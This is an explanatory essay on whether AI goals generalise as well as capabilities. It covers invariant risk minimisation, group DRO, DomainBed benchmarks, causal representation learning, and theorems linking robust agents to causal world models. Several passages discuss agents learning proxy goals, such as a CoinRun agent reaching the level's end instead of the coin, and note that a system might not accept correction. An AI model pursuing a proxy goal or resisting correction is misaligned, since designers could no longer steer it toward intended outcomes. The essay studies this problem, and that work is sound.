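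The feedback argument applies only if a system keeps learning after training. A network with frozen parameters that also can't learn from what it observes will correct neither its beliefs nor its goals. A system that can revise its beliefs during a task has the asymmetry, because its observations correct its beliefs but not its goals. Designers can reduce this asymmetry by continuing to give feedback on the system's behaviour, but only if they notice the wrong goal and the system still accepts correction.

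Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, just as recognising a good novel is easier than writing one. Human writing also contains a lot of information about what people value, so a language model should learn a great deal about values before it becomes highly capable. If so, its grasp of what people want could extend to situations where it doesn't yet know how to act.

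Quintin Pope (2023) criticises the analogy between evolution and AI training in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*. Evolution shaped genes, and each brain then learned most of what it knows within one lifetime. Human abilities grew quickly once people could pass knowledge on through culture, which evolution could not directly supervise. AI training adjusts the network itself, so Pope sees little reason to expect the same sudden break. This weakens the case for a sudden jump, but a gradual gain in ability could still reveal that a system had learned a proxy for the intended goal.

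Much of the disagreement is about what has to generalise. Millidge's argument is strongest for the ability to recognise what people value. Soares and Yudkowsky are concerned with what the system pursues, and they would expect a capable system to understand human values whether or not it shares them. An accurate model of what people value helps only if it controls the system's behaviour, and only if it stays accurate when a capable system searches for outcomes that the model will rate highly. Experiments on reward models and on the values of language models are more direct evidence about these two conditions than image classification results are.

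Measurements of classifier accuracy do not settle the dispute, because a classifier does not pursue a goal and its accuracy depends on both how well it detects features and which ones it uses. The steady lines show that skill at a task often carries over to mild shifts, and the reversals show that better training performance can come from relying more on a proxy. Neither result compares how far a capability and a goal generalise in the same system.

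The game experiments compare performance with the stability of the objective, and the answer depends on the shift. In CoinRun, the agents remained skilled when the coin was moved, but not when the image's contrast changed. When the coin's position varied somewhat during training, the intended goal also generalised beyond the training range.

A fairer test would train many agents of different ability, expose them to increasingly large shifts, and record what they can do separately from what they pursue. It would also have to control for general skill. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does this for language models. It removes the part of each shifted score that ordinary performance explains, then checks whether success on one shifted test still goes with success on another. The same correction could show whether agents that keep the intended goal under one shift also tend to keep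 it under the next, after accounting for their general skill.

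## Can training across several environments find features that stay reliable?

A spurious correlation is often stronger in some sources of data than in others, and this can help to expose it. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine training a classifier on photographs of cows from two countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in the other, 90% do. Developers usually shuffle their data together, which hides this difference. If they keep the two sets apart, they can look for features, such as the animal's shape, whose relation to the label is the same in both, and hope that the relation also holds in a third country.

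Researchers call each set of conditions an environment or a domain. Domain generalisation means training a model on several domains so that it does well in a new one.

### Ruling out unstable relations

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. It relies on a property of causal models. If outside changes affect any variables except the target itself, the distribution of the target given its direct causes stays the same. The linear version works as follows:

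1. Take every possible subset of the input variables and fit a linear model that predicts the target from it.
2. Discard the subset if a statistical test shows that the coefficients or the spread of the errors differ between environments.
3. Return the variables that all the surviving subsets have in common.

If each test wrongly discards a stable subset at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every variable on the final list is a true cause. This is because step 2 keeps the set of true causes with at least that probability, and when it does, step 3 can't return any variable outside that set.

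The list may be empty. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so even the empty subset passes the test and no causes are listed. CoinRun shows why this caution is useful. Suppose the target is the reward, and the inputs record whether the agent touched the coin and whether it reached the end of the level. In the training levels these always coincide, so each predicts the reward perfectly in every batch of levels. Each input therefore passes the test on its own, and because the two subsets have nothing in common, the list is empty, which is the right answer for these data. A trained agent can't abstain in this way, because it has to choose where to go.

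Peters and colleagues also prove that the list of causes is complete under certain conditions. In linear models with normally distributed noise, it is enough for the environments to include a separate change to each input variable. Sometimes a single change to the right cause is enough. But changing a variable unrelated to the others doesn't help to identify the causes. For example, no number of new background colours in CoinRun would help to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

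Developers can divide data into environments without knowing what changed between them. They can safely split it by date if the outcome had no influence on the date, but splitting by the outcome, or by something it affects, can destroy the stable relation. For example, a developer should not sort an agent's episodes into environments by whether a human approved of them.

The number of subsets doubles with each extra variable, so 20 variables give over a million subsets. The procedure also needs meaningful variables. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the causal relations in a photograph hold between the things it shows, not between its pixels.

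### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, learns the features as well. It treats a network as a function Φ, which turns an input into features, followed by a last layer w, which turns the features into a prediction. R_e is the average loss in environment e. The objective has two levels:

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

where w must also be the best possible last layer for Φ in each training environment taken alone.

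A feature such as green grass fails this condition, because the best weight for it depends on how often cows stand on grass. Solving a separate problem for every environment at each step would be very slow, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and minimises

Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

For each environment, the penalty measures whether multiplying the network's output by a slightly different number would lower the loss. The setting λ determines the penalty's weight.

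An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how this can remove a proxy. X₁, a cause of the target Y, has variance v. Y is X₁ plus noise of variance v. The proxy X₂ is an effect of Y, equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. One training environment has v = 10 and the other has v = 20. Ordinary regression on equal amounts of data from both environments puts a weight of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂. If someone then sets X₂ to a million, the predictions will be wrong by more than 900,000.

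For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂, some algebra shows that the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment only if

a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b + b²/v = 0.

Only the last term depends on the environment, so the equation can hold for both v = 10 and v = 20 only if b = 0. Then a must be 0 or 1, and a = 1 gives the lower loss. Two environments are therefore enough to eliminate the proxy, although it was the better predictor in both. (Invariant causal prediction would discard even X₁ here, because the noise in Y differs between the environments.)

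Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general result for linear models with d inputs and an r-dimensional representation. It requires about d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, or about 100 when d is 100 and r is 10. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks, but found that two environments were often enough in practice.

The best-known experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM) is the coloured-digit task that Pezeshki and colleagues later used. Colour predicts the label slightly better in one training environment than in the other, but usually indicates the wrong label in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the test. Without being given any information that colour was unreliable, IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test, not far below the test score of a network given only grey images.

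### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, does not look for stable relations. Developers divide the training data into groups, and training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise, over models f, the largest R_g(f) among the groups g.

In practice, group DRO gives more weight during training to groups with larger errors. Whether this removes a proxy depends on the groups. In the earlier example, the intended rule is right 75% of the time, while the spurious rule is right 90% of the time except in a small group, where it is right only 10% of the time. Ordinary training favours the spurious rule if the small group is rare enough. Group DRO favours the intended rule because its worst-group accuracy is 75%, compared with 10% for the spurious rule.

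In the coloured-digit task, by contrast, colour is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. Even the lower figure beats the 75% that shape can achieve, so giving up colour would not improve the worst-case accuracy that group DRO targets. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a solution to this kind of worst-case problem also satisfies the conditions for minimising some weighted average of the training losses. In the example with X₁ and X₂, any weighting of the two environments gives X₂ a coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21.

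Group DRO could help an agent if some training episodes already penalise the proxy and someone has labelled those episodes. It could, for instance, give more weight to the 2% of CoinRun levels in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. If the proxy merely earns less reward in some groups than in others, the agent can keep pursuing it.

### When the invariance penalty fails

IRM has a much weaker requirement, since it needs only the proxy's strength to differ between environments, but there may be many proxies. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that IRM can keep using spurious correlations unless there are more training environments than spurious features. Two environments were enough for X₁ and X₂ because there was only one proxy, but a realistic scene could contain hundreds.

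The practical penalty is also weaker than the condition it replaces, because it only tests whether rescaling the output would help. A model can pass this test while still relying on a proxy. Suppose the answer is +1 or −1. An intended cue matches it 90% of the time in every environment. A proxy matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, and the two cues make their errors independently. One model that passes multiplies the intended cue by 0.956 when the cues agree and by 0.294 when they disagree.

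Apart from rounding, this model's penalty is zero in both environments, and its mean squared errors are 0.30 and 0.33. The best model that ignores the proxy has an error of 0.36 in each. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for the model that uses the proxy, however large λ is. If the proxy later matches the answer only 10% of the time, that model's error rises to 0.76. The sign of its output still follows the intended cue, so the shift here damages its confidence but not its yes-or-no answers.

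*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRMv1 failed on variants of the coloured digits task, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and the digit was not. Success on the original task is therefore weak evidence that IRMv1 will find whichever feature is stable. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on its own coloured digits, using two ways of dividing them into environments. In one, the ratio of two colours for each label changed from 60:40 to 40:60. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, although a network that saw only grey images worked perfectly.

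### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for domain generalisation, but researchers had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets, which involved training 45,900 networks. For each dataset, the researchers hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm in each test, and repeated the whole study three times.

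Settings such as λ have to be chosen without seeing the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose them. The first picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second holds out a whole training domain at a time. The third uses images from the test domain, which wouldn't be available in a real application, but it shows what a method could achieve with ideal settings. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the first and third. CORAL is a method that matches the mean and covariance of a network's features across domains.

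| Method | All seven datasets, settings chosen on training domains | All seven datasets, settings chosen on test domain | Coloured digits, settings chosen on training domains | Coloured digits, settings chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

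No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ERM with the best published results on four datasets, and ERM beat them on all four. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images.

IRM's small lead in the second column comes entirely from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets it averages 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ERM. Its advantage on the digits disappears when developers can't use the test domain to choose its settings. A network that uses colour usually does better on the training domains than one that doesn't, so choosing settings by training accuracy counteracts the penalty. Choosing them by accuracy on held-out training domains helped little, with IRM scoring 36.3% on the digits and ERM 34.2%.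 Developers who choose between agents by their return in training would have the same problem.

### Are the benchmarks to blame?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about their own datasets. They asked why a network trained on realistic images should be able to classify cartoons, when a developer could easily collect a few labelled cartoons. They also noted that in every dataset except the coloured digits, a change of domain alters how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Salaudeen and colleagues later made a similar argument, that most leading benchmarks contain no shift that would make spurious features harmful.

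Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a reason to expect ERM to do well on such datasets. When people label images by looking at them, the label depends on the image in much the same way in every environment. If a single rule is right in all of them, fitting all the training data perfectly is a sensible way to look for it. Invariance should matter more when the label comes from something other than looking at the image, such as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

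DomainBed is therefore strong evidence that these methods add little when only the style of the images changes. It is weaker evidence about reversed correlations, because only one of its datasets has them. On that dataset, IRM's benefit depended on information that developers won't have, which is a practical weakness.

### Where the comparison stands in 2025 and 2026

Recent results on the same datasets look similar. For PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports average accuracies of 85.5% for ERM, 83.5% for IRM, 84.4% for group DRO and 86.5% for a 2025 method. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still cites DomainBed's result as its reason for running a controlled comparison.

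Larger reported gains may not replicate. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife camera photographs, researchers had reported 56.4% for IB-ERM, a method that limits how much information a network's features carry, and 46.1% for ERM. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both methods and got 50.3% for IB-ERM and 49.0% for ERM, reducing the gap from about ten points to about one.

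It is also hard to establish a small difference with only a few datasets. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) compared a new method with ERM and other variants in 384 runs. ERM scored higher than the full method on all four datasets, by 0.77 to 2.96 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (exact test, p = 0.125). If the test considers only the direction of each difference, four datasets cannot give a smaller p-value, because all four differences would point the same way by chance one time in eight.

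Large pretrained models leave even less room for improvement on these datasets. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) does the opposite of IRM by giving the classifier a description of the domain, such as "a pencil sketch". With features from a medium-sized CLIP model, this raised average accuracy on PACS from 96.70% to 96.79%. With the largest CLIP model, accuracy was 98.59% with or without the description.

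SWAD is the best candidate for a reliable improvement, although it isn't designed to find invariant features. It averages a network's weights from different points in training, which approximates combining the predictions of several networks. In a comparison in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025), SWAD beat ERM on all five datasets and raised average accuracy from 63.3% to 66.9%. Adding IRM to SWAD lowered the average to 65.4%.

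Vuong and colleagues combined SWAD with their own method, subspace representation alignment, and reached 67.9% average accuracy. They claim that their method beats every baseline on every dataset, but on one dataset it scored 76.4% without SWAD, below IRM's 78.5%. These results come from the method's developers, so the lead of about one point over SWAD needs independent confirmation. None of these averages shows whether a model stopped using a proxy, because averaging weights could improve accuracy for other reasons.

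### Why domain generalisation fails in theory

Vuong and colleagues explain the disappointing results by distinguishing the conditions necessary for generalisation from those that guarantee it. To be optimal in every possible domain, a model must be optimal in each training domain, and its features must keep all the information about the stable causes of the label. A guarantee also requires a stronger condition, such as features that contain nothing except the stable causes, or training domains that cover every combination of stable and spurious factors. With only a few domains, nobody can check whether these stronger conditions hold.

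On their account, most methods push a network to meet the stronger requirements, which can make it violate the necessary ones. For example, some methods force features to have the same distribution in every domain. If cows are common in one domain and rare in another, accurate features can't have the same distribution in both, so the network has to make mistakes. Limiting the information in the features is also risky because a network may keep a simple cue and discard a complex one that it will need later.

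Vuong and colleagues tested this second risk on PACS. When they made the limit on information 100 times stronger, accuracy on photographs barely changed, from 97.7% to 97.5%, but accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. In an agent, a method that suppresses a proxy could similarly remove information the agent needs to pursue the intended goal. Retraining the last layer would not help in that case, because that layer can only use features the network still has.

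*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* points out that a model that uses only some of the true causes can look perfectly stable across the training environments, yet fail when a cause it ignores starts to vary. Passing every invariance test so far therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the whole intended rule.

Even a model that uses exactly the right features has a limited guarantee of generalising. In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) divide the factors that produce an image into core ones, which determine the label, and non-core ones, such as style and background. They prove that a model generalises optimally to a new domain if it ignores the non-core factors, has the lowest possible training loss, and meets only core factors that appeared in training. The guarantee therefore covers images with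 entirely new styles and backgrounds, but not images with new core factors.

Suppose the scheduler that books Alice's social life has learned to rely only on her preferences and responds correctly to every preference in its training data. The theorem then covers new cities and restaurants, but it does not cover the pandemic if nobody in the training data ever preferred a video call.

### From stable predictions to stable goals

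DomainBed and the later comparisons test image classifiers. Arjovsky and colleagues mention agents only in a closing dialogue, in which a character suggests treating RL episodes as different environments, so that a policy learns the parts of its behaviour that lead to reward in all of them. In CoinRun, this would not help when the coin is always at the end of the level. If the coin is elsewhere in some levels, ordinary training may be enough, as it largely was when this was true of 2% of levels. An invariance method would help most where the proxy earns more reward than the intended goal in every training environment, but by a varying amount. This could happen if the reward is sometimes wrong, as with noisy labels.

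Agents also influence their own data, because a policy reaches different states as it improves, which changes the environments it learns from. The basic procedure of Peters and colleagues excludes feedback loops that pass through the target, and an agent creates such a loop when the reward it has received influences what it does next. They also describe a variant that allows some feedback, but its test is much harder to compute.

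Human feedback raises a different difficulty, because a proxy can be more stable than the intended feature. Engineers at many companies might label code as correct or incorrect but all overlook the same subtle bugs. An engineer's judgement would then have the same relation to the label everywhere, while the relation between actual correctness and the label would vary with how common those bugs are at each company. Training for invariance would therefore favour predicting the engineers' judgements over judging the code itself. Developers could plant known bugs in some environments and label them correctly, but that would change how the labels arise, violating Peters and colleagues' assumption that nothing intervenes on the target. Neither feature would then have a constant relation to the labels unless the developers also corrected the mistakes in all the other environments.

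## Does learning causes rather than correlations protect a goal?

Invariant causal prediction and IRM search for stable relations, which researchers hope are causal. Many also expect causal knowledge to help more generally, because a cause keeps producing its effect when the correlations around it change. If touching the coin causes reward and reaching the end of the level only coincides with reward, an agent that had learned the difference might seem less likely to run past the coin.

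The hope that learning causes will protect a goal rests on three claims: that causes still predict well when other features fail, that a system can find those causes in raw data such as pixels, and that an agent that copes with many distribution shifts must have learned what causes what. Even if all three are true, an agent could use its causal knowledge to pursue the wrong outcome.

### Do causes predict better after a shift?

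The mathematical case for causes is about the worst outcome. Suppose a fixed mechanism produces a target Y from its direct causes plus some noise, and a predictor sees all of those causes. A new domain may set the input features to any values, however extreme, but it leaves the mechanism behind Y alone. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, restate the known result that the causal coefficients then have the smallest worst-case error:

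θ_causal = the θ that minimises the largest value, over all such domains Q, of E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(X))].

A predictor that gives any weight to an effect of Y has no such protection.

Even with this guarantee, a causal predictor can do worse than ordinary regression under moderate shifts. Take the earlier example in which X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it, with a variance of 10 for X₁ and for the noise in Y, and a variance of 1 for the noise in X₂. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a mean squared error of 10. Ordinary regression on both features predicts X₁/11 + 10X₂/11, with an error of about 0.9. If the variance of the noise in X₂ rises to w, the regression's error becomes (10 + 100w)/121, so the causal predictor is more accurate only when w is more than 12.

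Nastl and Hardt tested whether shifts in real data are strong enough that models using only causal features predict best. They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task divides its cases into domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. The researchers consulted published studies, government bodies and a medical practitioner to sort the features by their relation to the target. For diabetes, they counted education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causes. They classed obesity and diet as "arguably causal", since a diagnosis also changes how people eat, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects.

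They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features and chose the settings using only the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models given every feature were more accurate than models given only causes, both in the training domains and in the new one. Their accuracy also fell by less between domains, allowing for the margin of error. Adding known effects of the target to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain. IRM, which they could run on eight of the tasks, typically did no better than standard models limited to the causes or possible causes. Algorithms that search for causes, including invariant causal prediction, either failed to run or chose variables that worked no better than the researchers' own selection.

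Some of the causal sets were tiny, with only 5 of 7,491 features in two hospital tasks. This helps explain why the models using them were less accurate overall, but not why their accuracy held up no better after the shift. Models using the wider sets of possible causes also did worse than models using all the features, even though the wider sets often included most of them (25 of 28 in a task about food stamps).

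Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that many of the supposed causes had not behaved like causes. In three datasets where causal models had done especially badly, they looked at how much each feature's relation to the target changed between domains. Several of the features whose relation changed most, such as place of birth and race in predicting income, had been labelled causal by Nastl and Hardt. For many non-causal features, the relation barely changed. A true causal mechanism should stay the same across domains, so Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables had interfered. Place of birth, for instance, could matter more for income in some areas than in others because employers differ in ways the data don't describe.

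They also built an artificial example in which the causal model wins:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of other features, and s is 1 in training. A model that uses everything does better if s stays at 1, while a model that uses only x does better if s changes to −1. If the features in r are independent with variance 1, the squared weights in b add up to 1 and the noise has variance 1, the full model's mean squared error rises from 1 to 5, while the causal model's error is 2 in both cases. This shows that stable features beat unstable ones when the shift is severe. It says less about causes, because the equation treats x and r alike as inputs to y, and only the change of sign makes r unreliable.

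The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory but suggest that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, and the reply gives evidence that those assumptions did not hold. But if the only way to recognise a real cause is to check that its relation to the target stayed the same, a developer can't follow the advice to rely on causes before the shift has happened.

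In CoinRun, the reward depends on touching the coin, but the agent sees only pixels, which are effects of where the coin is. The agent must also, therefore, infer what the level contains from those pixels before it can attend to causes rather than effects.

### Can a system recover the right variables?

Causal representation learning tries to solve this problem. *Toward Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as learning, from raw data such as images, both the variables that produced the data and the causal relations between those variables. A system that did this in CoinRun would describe a level by the positions of the coin, the wall and the enemies. It could then predict what would happen if someone moved one of them and left the rest alone.

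Unlabelled data from a single setting are not enough. Suppose that two hidden factors, z₁ and z₂, are independent and each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Like z₁ and z₂, u₁ and u₂ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Either pair could have produced the same images with exactly the same frequencies, so no amount of data is enough to tell which pair is real. If z₁ is the position of the coin and z₂ is the position of the wall, each u is a meaningless blend of the two.

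In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that unsupervised learning cannot separate independent factors without assumptions about both the models and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to identify those with well-separated factors without labels.

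Interventions can supply the missing information. Suppose a second environment raises the variance of z₁ from 1 to 4 and leaves z₂ unchanged. The true factors are still independent, but u₁ and u₂ now have a correlation of 0.6. A system that assumes the true factors are independent in both environments can therefore reject u₁ and u₂. If the data are a linear mixture of the factors, comparing the data's covariances in the two environments recovers both factors, except for their order and scale.

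Real factors usually influence one another, which makes them harder to recover. Squires and colleagues showed in 2023 that the data need to include an intervention on each hidden variable, even when every relation is linear. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in the same year that two different interventions on each variable are enough for relations of any shape, under some technical conditions. Ordinary training data rarely include interventions on every variable.

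Meeting the assumptions may not be enough in practice. For *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), Gamella, Bing and Runge built an optical experiment whose true factors were the apparatus settings. They tested methods chosen to represent the main approaches, and all of them failed to recover the factors. Most also failed on a simpler, simulated version of the data.

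Networks can still learn useful variables even when nothing guarantees that they will. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, cite a language model that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The model represented the board internally, and when the researchers edited this representation, the model's predictions changed to match the edited board, even for positions outside the training distribution. But the researchers already knew what a board looks like and could search the model for a representation of it.

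For a goal, even uncertainty about order and scale can matter. A system might recover the coin and the end of the level as two separate variables, with nothing to indicate which one to value. A recovered variable may also have the wrong sign, so that raising it lowers the real quantity. When the mixing is not linear, the scale may be stretched unevenly, which affects choices between risky options. Suppose the real quantity is z, but the system recovers z³. Two agents can each have z = 1 for certain, or take an even chance of z = 0 or z = 1.5. An agent that maximises the average of z takes the certain option, since 1 is more than 0.75. An agent that maximises the average of z³ takes the gamble, since about 1.69 is more than 1. The two agents would still agree on every choice between certain outcomes.

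Labels or rewards from training could settle these questions, unless a proxy fits them as well as the goal does.

### Must a robust agent know what causes what?

Richens and Everitt argue that any agent that adapts well enough to distribution shifts must already have causal knowledge, so designers may not need to aim for it.

Their agent makes a single decision, based on observations, to maximise a utility that depends on the decision and on variables in the environment. The decision can't affect those variables, as when a model labels a photograph. A shift is a local intervention, which changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or moving an object a certain distance. A shift can also be a random choice between such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred and has to respond without retraining. Responding to an unknown shift is harder, so it requires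 at least the same knowledge. The best policy also has to depend on the environment, because otherwise the agent could always make the same decision without knowing anything else.

Richens and Everitt prove three theorems about this agent:

1. If its policy is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, those policies determine the complete causal graph, and all its probabilities, for everything upstream of the utility. The only exceptions are environments with very finely balanced probabilities or utilities.
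2. If its regret, the shortfall in utility against the best policy, is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in this model grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.
3. In the other direction, an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best policy for any utility over its variables, under any intervention. An approximate model gives policies with small regret.

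The intuition, according to the Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, is that to control the utility despite disturbances, the agent must account for whatever directly influences the utility, then whatever influences those things, and so on.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, work through a small case that shows how an agent's choices can reveal probabilities. To make it concrete, suppose that an agent has to predict whether a road is wet and scores 1 point for being right. Without rain, the road is dry 70% of the time. With rain, it is dry 10% of the time. An observer doesn't know these figures but can tell the agent about interventions and watch what it predicts:

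1. If the observer prevents rain, the agent predicts a dry road.
2. If the observer hoses the road, the agent predicts a wet one.
3. The observer now prevents rain with probability q and otherwise hoses the road. If p is the chance of a dry road without rain, predicting "dry" scores qp on average and predicting "wet" scores 1 − qp. The agent changes its prediction where the two are equal, at q = 1/(2p).
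4. The agent changes its prediction at q = 5/7, so p must be 0.7.

The same procedure with rain gives a 10% chance of a dry road. Because the two figures differ, the observer can conclude that rain affects the road, without looking inside the agent or asking it about rain.

In these theorems, "learned" means only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a causal model. The theorems do not show that the agent stores a causal graph or reasons with one.

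### Agents that act over time

Most agents affect their surroundings, as a self-driving car does when it changes the traffic around it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the result to such cases in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. The algorithm in their shorter paper requires optimal policies, a fully specified utility and some prior knowledge of the variables around the decision. It also leaves out the mechanisms of the variables that the decision directly affects, so it does not recover everything the agent may know about its own actions.

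Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal and keep the environment the same. Their agent receives a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another. On every goal with up to n steps, it has to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

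√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The observer gives the agent a choice between two goals, such as making a transition happen at most 30 times in 100 attempts or making it happen more than 30 times. The observer varies this number and estimates the transition's probability from where the agent's choice switches. If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one, the estimate is off by at most 0.14 when n is 51 and 0.07 when n is 201. So an agent that can handle long tasks must know its environment well, even if it often fails. But an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities.

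Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

Adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. Suppose two variables always change together from one step to the next. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing which variable influences the other, but it needs to know this once someone intervenes on one of them.

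An agent in a new environment usually has to find out that something has changed. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that tells them apart. Suppose every good policy passes through this state, and the wrong action there loses 1 unit of value, or 0.9 when discounted to the first step. If the agent is within 0.09 of the best possible value in both environments, the distributions of its memory contents in the two must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

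This helps explain why the agent in the experiment by Shah and colleagues followed a misleading partner. To do well with both good and bad partners, it would have had to remember which kind it was with, but its training never required it to.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces worst-case regret with average regret and allows agents to choose at random. The basic argument considers an agent betting on one of two complementary outcomes. If one outcome has a 75% chance and the agent falls 5% short of the best possible success rate, it can bet on the less likely outcome at most 7.5% of the time. If the chance is 55%, the same shortfall allows it to do so up to 27.5% of the time. Good performance therefore requires an agent to learn a distinction only when getting it wrong would substantially lower its success rate. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that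 an agent must tell states apart when the difference never affects whether it achieves its goals.

### An accurate model can serve the wrong goal

All these results take the goal as given. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows the utility and that no shift changes it. Yamin and colleagues assume that the reward works the same way in every environment. The theorem from Richens and colleagues recovers a model of the world from a policy and a goal. They compare it with the older problems of planning, which works out a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a model. None of the three methods can derive both the goal and the model from the policy alone.

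The road example shows why causal knowledge doesn't identify a goal. A second agent could score its point for a wrong prediction. It would predict a wet road wherever the first agent predicts a dry one, and it would also change its prediction at q = 5/7. Both agents would have learned the same facts about rain and roads. Richens and Everitt's third theorem shows that those facts are enough to pursue either goal, or any other goal that depends on the same variables.

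Robust performance can still be evidence about a goal if we measure it against the utility the designers intended. If an agent has low regret by that utility under every shift, it behaves as its designers want under all of them, whatever is going on inside it. Richens and Everitt count moving an object as a local intervention, so an agent that runs past a moved coin is not robust by the designers' utility. But it may be perfectly robust by the utility of reaching the end of the level, in which case it must have an accurate model of whatever affects its chances of getting there.

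We therefore can't tell which utility an agent is robust for just by seeing that it understands its environment or stays skilful in many new settings. We can learn more from how it behaves in situations that distinguish between possible utilities, but training that is ambiguous in Friedl and colleagues' sense contains no such situations.

The variables missing from an agent's causal model might be better evidence of its goal than the ones it contains. The theorems only require an agent to learn about variables upstream of its own utility, so an agent whose goal is to reach the end of the level need not learn what determines the coin's position. If researchers extracted a causal model from a CoinRun agent and the coin was missing, they would have good reason to doubt that the agent was seeking coins. Finding the coin in the model would be much weaker evidence that it was, as the maze network's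 treatment of the cheese shows.

To extract the agent's model, an observer has to guess its utility, and may be able to detect a wrong guess. If the observer hoses the road, for example, the contrary agent predicts that it is dry, which no agent trying to be right would do. This check works because the observer can directly control the variable that the utility depends on. An observer who could change only the weather would find a wrong guess harder to detect, because the contrary agent would predict a wet road without rain and a dry one with it, just like an honest agent in a world where rain dried the roads.

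Causal knowledge also makes an agent better at pursuing a wrong goal. Richens and Everitt suggest that training on many environments encourages agents to learn causal models, which they could use for tasks they never trained on. An agent that has learned a proxy goal could use these models to pursue that goal in unfamiliar settings, like the planning agent with a biased reward model that Ngo and colleagues describe. But if designers discovered the wrong goal, they might be able to correct it without having to reteach the agent much about the world.

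### Shifts that introduce new variables

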